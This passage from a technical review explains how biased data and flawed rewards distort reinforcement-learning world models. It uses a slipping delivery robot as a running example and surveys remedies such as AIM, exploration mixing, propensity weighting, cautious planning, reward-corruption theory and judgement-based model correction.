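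The test is very strict. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the average error is multiplied by 360, and the total reward cannot exceed 10. To guarantee a loss below 1, the average error must be under 0.003. A model that puts the wet slip rate at 0.10 instead of 0.50 has an error of 0.4 on wet tiles. Engineers also cannot measure the true error everywhere, so WAKER relies on estimates. Rigter and colleagues found that WAKER produced better and more robust policies than several alternatives in simulated control tasks.

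Broad exploration can waste effort on things no task will need, as it did on two of the hard tasks that Chen and colleagues gave their passive agents.

### Looking for the effects of actions

*Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (Bateman, Yin et al., 2026) argues that a robot should look for data that reveal what its actions do. The paper measures this with the conditional mutual information $I(A;S'\mid S)$, which is how much knowing the action improves the best possible prediction of the next state. If a robot takes two actions equally often and they always lead to different results, the value is 1 bit. If it takes one of them 99% of the time, the value is 0.08 bits, so a model can ignore the action and still predict almost perfectly.

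A model provably cannot gain more than this amount from knowing the action. The proof assumes the model is tested on the same mix of actions as in the data, so it does not rule out good predictions for rare actions. It does show how little wrong predictions for those actions would hurt the model's training score.

Their method, AIM, gives the robot a reward for each transition:

$$r = \ln\frac{q(a \mid s,s')}{\beta(a \mid s)} + \ln\frac{\rho(s)}{d(s)}$$

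In the first term, $\beta$ is the probability of the action in the existing data, and $q$ is its probability once the next state is known. The term is large when the next state reveals an action that would have been hard to guess. In the second term, $\rho$ is the desired share of a state and $d$ is its actual share, so the robot gets more reward in states that are scarce in the data.

Bateman and colleagues tested AIM on a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block. They began with 3,000 expert demonstrations and added 500 episodes from one of several sources. The table shows how well the resulting models predicted the positions of the arm and the block, on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested each model on a weak policy that imitates the experts and on a policy that pushes the block away from its goal.

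| Training data | Imitating the experts | Pushing the block away |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 demonstrations | 0.203 | 0.147 |
| 3,000 plus 500 recoveries from mistakes | 0.215 | 0.169 |
| 3,000 plus 500 from a prediction-error bonus | 0.186 | 0.158 |
| 3,000 plus 500 from AIM | 0.344 | 0.165 |
| 300,000 demonstrations | 0.224 | 0.198 |

For behaviour close to the experts', adding 500 AIM episodes improved predictions more than adding 297,000 demonstrations. The AIM episodes helped much less with the unfamiliar policy, where the large set of demonstrations did best. They also mainly improved predictions of the arm, whose separate score rose from 0.267 to 0.485, while the block's rose from 0.322 to 0.403. The prediction-error bonus raised the block's score almost as much, to 0.393, but made predictions of the arm worse.

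AIM needs several additional models to estimate the probabilities in its reward, and engineers have to retrain them as data accumulate. Some of this work may be avoidable, because collecting all 500 episodes with the first set of estimates gave a slightly better imitation score, 0.379. All these results come from simulation.

### Flawed exploration bonuses

An agent that explores without a task reward usually still has a reward to pursue. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020), for example, uses an "exploration-driven reward" in its exploration phase. A badly chosen bonus of this kind can skew the data as a faulty sensor does. This happened in Bhaskara and Wang's grid, where a bonus for prediction error kept the agent among patterns that changed at random.

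Some bonuses are vulnerable to this noise. Suppose the robot receives a bonus equal to its squared error in predicting slips. Even a perfect model has a larger average error on wet tiles (0.25) than on dry ones (0.09), so the robot would keep seeking out wet tiles long after it had learned everything about them.

A bonus for uncertainty about the slip rate itself avoids this problem because it shrinks as the agent gathers data. After $n$ visits to tiles with a slip rate of $p$, the variance of the estimate is about $p(1-p)/n$, which falls to 0.0025 after 100 wet crossings. Disagreement between models, which Plan2Explore uses, should fade in the same way, because models with enough data on wet tiles will all estimate a slip rate near 0.50, even though none can predict the next slip.

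The first term of AIM's reward also resists noise. If the next observation is random, it contains no information about the action, so $q$ equals $\beta$ and the term is zero. The second term is less resistant, because a screen full of static keeps producing images that are not in the data.

A bonus for disagreement can also disappear while the models' predictions are still wrong. This happens when the models use a single slip rate for all tiles, because they soon agree with one another. Active learning bias can arise in this way, and more exploration of the same kind will not remove it.

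### Mixing in other data

Engineers can let an agent pursue its usual reward and add data from elsewhere. Ross and Bagnell's procedure takes half of each new batch from a separate exploration source, such as a human expert. They stress that the exploration data must remain a substantial share of the dataset as it grows. Otherwise, the fitting method can produce a model that suits the agent's usual behaviour but fits the exploration data poorly.

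Suppose the robot estimates a single slip rate for all tiles, and its log starts with 1,000 exploratory steps, half of them on wet tiles. After 99,000 ordinary steps, 10% of them on wet tiles, the estimate is 0.142, almost the same as the 0.14 it would reach without exploration. If half of every batch is exploratory, the estimate stays at 0.22 however long the log becomes.

Given enough rounds and good planning, the procedure guarantees that either the agent finds a policy that compares well with any policy the exploration data cover, or none of the candidate models fits the combined data well. In the second case, engineers know they need a more flexible type of model.

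Ross and Bagnell tested the procedure on a simulated helicopter that had to hover and circle a point with its nose facing inwards. They tried three exploration sources: an expert controller, the same controller with added noise, and random variations around the desired path. Their procedure worked well with all three. In each of two hovering tasks, a model trained on a fixed batch worked well with only one of the three sources. An older method that used expert data only in the first round improved at first and then stalled.

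The procedure requires a new plan in every round, and the helicopter experiments ran for 50 to 100 rounds. On a real machine, each round would also require testing a controller that might be dangerous.

Adding failures to the practice data takes little extra effort, because the agent produces them anyway. Including them made the world model of Guo and colleagues much less optimistic. But Bateman and colleagues doubt that failures alone are enough. A policy visits different situations as it improves, and failures from one stage of training may not cover the others.

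Data that the agent did not gather itself can also help, as long as the source does not have the same flawed reward. Outside data helped language models that were trained on their own output.

Kim and colleagues calculate how many recordings each action still needs. For action $b$ in scene $x$, the shortfall is

$$n\left[\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|\,M} - \hat{\pi}_b(b \mid x)\right]_+$$

Here $n$ is the number of recordings, $|\mathcal{B}|$ is the number of possible actions, $\hat{\pi}_b(b \mid x)$ is the action's estimated share of the data, and $M$ is the largest weight engineers allow for one recording. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero. With 1,000 recordings, two routes and $M = 10$, each route should make up at least 5% of the data. If the wet route makes up 1%, the robot needs 40 more recordings of it.

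They compared this rule with others on a simulated arm that pushes blocks. In the starting data, only 0.5% of recordings departed from a default action. The table shows the regret, scaled so that a random action averages 1.

| Source of 300 new recordings | Regret |
|---|---|
| No new recordings | 0.73 |
| Actions with the largest shortfall | 0.30 |
| All actions equally | 0.31 |
| The action the model ranks highest | 0.34 |
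| Where the model is most uncertain | 0.38 |
| The original policy | 0.38 |
| The planner's own choices | 0.41 |

Collecting recordings where data were missing worked best, but spreading them evenly over all actions worked almost as well. Targeting the gaps helped more when the researchers had to divide a budget between well-covered and poorly covered situations. In that case, targeted collection needed 600 recordings to reach a regret of 0.13, while an even split needed 900.

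Adding another 300 recordings from the original policy nearly halved the regret, even though those recordings should contain only one or two unusual actions. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from something other than better coverage.

### Reweighting the data

When engineers cannot collect more data, for example because the robot is no longer on site, they may still be able to correct for how it gathered the data they have. Propensity weighting counts each observation in inverse proportion to its propensity, the probability that the system gathers it, so observations the system was unlikely to gather count for more.

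Suppose 90% of the robot's steps were on dry tiles and the engineers want a model for routes that are half wet. They divide the desired share of each kind of tile by its actual share. Each dry step gets a weight of $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ and each wet step a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$. The single slip rate then moves from 0.14 to

$$0.9 \times 0.56 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 5 \times 0.50 \approx 0.30$$

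which is what a robot with a working sensor would have learned. The price is precision, because a few wet steps now have a large influence. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For 1,000 steps, the result is $1000^2/2778 \approx 360$, so the weighted log is about as informative as 360 equally weighted steps. If only 1% of the steps had been on wet tiles, that number would be about 40.

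The corrected model is still wrong about every tile, since no tile has a slip rate of 0.30. If the robot estimates separate rates for wet and dry tiles, reweighting changes neither, because all observations of the same tile type have the same weight. If the robot never crossed a wet tile, it has no wet-tile observations to reweight. Reweighting requires every relevant case to have some chance of appearing in the data, which statisticians call the positivity condition.

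Recommender systems often break this condition because many never recommend an item to the same person twice. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) presents CAFL, a method to deal with this. CAFL weights each rating by the inverse of the probability that the system would recommend that item, given what it had inferred about users at the time. The system already calculates this probability, so engineers don't have to guess it. When the probability at one step is zero, CAFL uses ratings from other steps, which assumes that the person's reaction to the item does not change.

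One simulation had 3,000 users and 1,000 items, with 20 ratings from each user as training data. Without correction, the squared error on randomly chosen items was 2.001. It fell to 1.990 with weights based on popularity, 1.896 with the best earlier correction and 1.818 with CAFL, which is 9% below the uncorrected error. CAFL also improved accuracy in two further simulations, but a recommender trained on randomly chosen items usually did better.

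Krauth and colleagues also tested whether feedback makes recommendations more alike. They compared a recommender that learned from its own recommendations with one that learned from random items. In a simulation based on film ratings, feedback made users' recommendations more similar, and CAFL reduced the effect. But in a simulation based on Chaney and colleagues' simulation, the recommender that learned from random items produced more similar recommendations than the one with feedback, and CAFL also raised similarity.

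Homogenisation therefore does not always result from feedback. Chaney and colleagues compared recommenders against an ideal one, so the excess similarity they found could partly reflect the type of algorithm or the amount of data. Engineers who see recommendations converge should make a comparison like this one before attributing this to the feedback loop.

Reweighting can also make a robot's decisions worse. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, weighting alone raised average regret from 0.126 to 0.173 across four tasks with good coverage. It helped a block-pushing arm when 5% of recordings departed from the default action, cutting regret from 0.25 to 0.17, and further weighting towards the planner's own choices cut it to 0.14. When only 0.5% of recordings departed from the default, weighting had almost no effect on this task, although it helped on two others. Kim and colleagues therefore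 use validation data to decide whether to apply weighting.

### Planning cautiously

An agent can also use a distorted model safely by avoiding plans that rely on its weakest predictions. *RENEW* describes two such methods. MOPO lowers the predicted return of a plan when several models disagree about it, and MOReL stops an imagined sequence of events once uncertainty passes a threshold. A penalty of the first kind replaces the reward $r$ with

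$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

where $u$ is the estimated uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

For example, the robot's model predicted 12 seconds for a wet route that takes 20, so the robot chose it over a dry detour that takes 16.8 seconds. If the penalty adds 0.6 seconds for each of the route's 10 wet tiles, the estimate rises to 18 seconds and the robot correctly chooses the detour.

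But the robot would make the same choice if wet tiles were as safe as dry ones and the wet route really took 12 seconds. It would avoid the better route and never collect the data that would reduce its uncertainty. The uncertainty penalty has the same effect on the log as the faulty sensor, because both keep the robot on dry tiles. An exploration bonus is the same term with the opposite sign, so engineers could use the bonus in supervised trials and the penalty in normal work.

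The penalty also works only as well as the uncertainty estimate it uses. An estimate based on disagreement will miss the error in models with a single slip rate, just as the exploration bonus does.

In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, extra caution did not make up for missing data. With the poorest coverage and 300 new recordings, the ordinary planner had an average regret of 0.44. Given the same recordings, three cautious rules that used a single model did worse, at 0.46 to 0.50, and one based on ten models did slightly better, at 0.43. This comparison probably understates the value of caution, because the ordinary planner already favoured actions that were common in the data.

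More planning does not make up for missing data. With moderate data coverage, considering 128 actions instead of 16 cut one model's regret from 0.39 to 0.18. With the poorest coverage, considering more than 16 actions did not reduce regret further.

### Repairing the reward

If designers can find the flaw in the reward, they can stop it from skewing more data. Everitt and colleagues show why an agent usually cannot find the flaw by itself. They compare any true reward between 0 and 1 with its opposite, 1 minus that reward. If each is corrupted in a different way, the two can produce exactly the same observed rewards. An agent that earns 70% of the maximum under one would earn 30% under the other, and it cannot tell which one it faces. They prove that without some assumption about the corruption, every policy has a worst-case loss at least half that of the worst policy.

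Knowing that corruption is rare does not guarantee that an agent will do well. In some constructed cases, rewards are wrong in only two places, yet an agent that tries to maximise the true reward still does almost as badly as possible. This is because an agent in ordinary reinforcement learning observes the reward for a place only while it is there. For example, the robot's sensor adds a bonus on every dry tile, and no reading from anywhere else contradicts it.

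Richer feedback can solve this problem by letting an agent learn about the reward for one place while it is in another. If at most $q$ places give false information, the agent can find the true reward by observing each place either from one known to be reliable or from more than $2q$ different places. In the second case, most of the observations must be correct. For example, if at most two places are unreliable, observations from five places are enough.

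For the robot, a supervisor in the office could watch a recording of a long dry detour and score it. Everitt and colleagues consider such evaluations more promising than having the agent watch a person act, because a person's actions reveal little about distant alternatives. Feedback from many places fails if it all contains the same mistake, for example if every supervisor overvalues dry detours.

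Their proof also relies on random exploration, which can be extremely slow. For an environment with 100 states and four actions, where travel between any two states takes at most five steps on average, the proof guarantees success only within about 21 trillion steps. A practical system would have to choose what to evaluate.

When richer feedback is unavailable, Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random among states with high observed rewards instead of always taking the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and good states are common, this limits the average loss to about 0.06 per step, out of a maximum reward of 1. Quantilisation would help the robot little, because the faulty sensor affects every dry tile. If a fifth of the floor is dry, the limit rises to 0.69.

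### Correcting the model with people's judgements

People can sometimes correct a world model without new data from the environment. In *RENEW*, the model generates possible outcomes and a judge picks the more realistic of two. If the model gives outcomes $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$ the log-probabilities $\ell(\sigma^0)$ and $\ell(\sigma^1)$, the training method treats the chance of preferring $\sigma^0$ as

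$$P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell(\sigma^0)-\ell(\sigma^1))}}$$

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.2 to stopping at a wall and 0.8 to passing through it. The formula gives a 20% chance that a judge will prefer stopping. If the judge does prefer stopping, training makes it more likely and passing through less likely.

The question engineers ask the judge matters. If they ask which outcome is better for the task, the judge may choose the one where the robot passes through the wall, because it arrives sooner. Training on that answer would strengthen an error that a planner could exploit.

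*RENEW* concentrates its questions on transitions where several models disagree. In tests on simulated mazes with 1,600 judgements, it raised the share of correct predictions from 84–88% to 94–97%, depending on the size of the maze. Questions chosen without regard to uncertainty raised it to 90–93%. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the same approach of ignoring uncertainty made the model worse, while *RENEW* reduced its error by about a third.

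These judgements contain much less information than direct observations. Models trained from scratch needed about a million judgements to match 1,000 recorded transitions in some environments. The judge was a program with access to the true environment, so the results do not show how well human judges would do. The tests measured prediction errors and uncertainty, not whether an agent made better decisions.

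Judgements about realism work well for obvious errors, such as passing through walls. They would not help much with the robot's slip rates, because slipping and not slipping on a wet tile both look realistic. Someone has to count the slips to learn that the rate is 50% and not 10%.

### When the reward is corrected late

Correcting the reward does not change the existing log. If designers can calculate the new reward from the stored states and actions, they can relabel the old records. Relabeling corrects the model's reward predictions but adds no records of wet crossings.

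The model's form determines how quickly the rest of it recovers. Suppose an engineer repairs the sensor after 10,000 steps, and the robot then takes half its steps on wet tiles. If the model has a single slip rate and learns from the whole log, its estimate rises from 0.14 to 0.22 after another 10,000 steps. It needs 150,000 new steps to reach 0.29, because the old data still count. Engineers can speed up the recovery by reweighting or discarding old records, although discarding them may remove the only evidence about some places.

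If the model has separate slip rates for wet and dry tiles, the old records do no harm, and whether the robot corrects a wrong wet rate depends on the direction of the error. A robot that underestimates the rate will cross wet tiles once the sensor works, slip often and soon learn the true rate, though it will lose some parcels. A robot that overestimates it may keep avoiding wet tiles even under a correct reward, because of the hot stove effect. A corrected reward therefore tends to fix errors that make neglected options look too good, but it can leave errors that make them look too bad.

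Engineers can deal with both kinds of error by collecting exploration data when they correct the reward. Ross and Bagnell's warning about small shares of exploration data applies strongly here, because a few supervised wet crossings would barely change a single slip rate fitted to a long log collected under the old reward.

Experiments have not yet shown how much exploration such a correction needs. In Wan and colleagues' grid, one model still reflected the old policy's behavior after the reward changed. Chen and colleagues found that 10% self-generated data was generally enough for their passive agents, but the reward in their experiments never changed.
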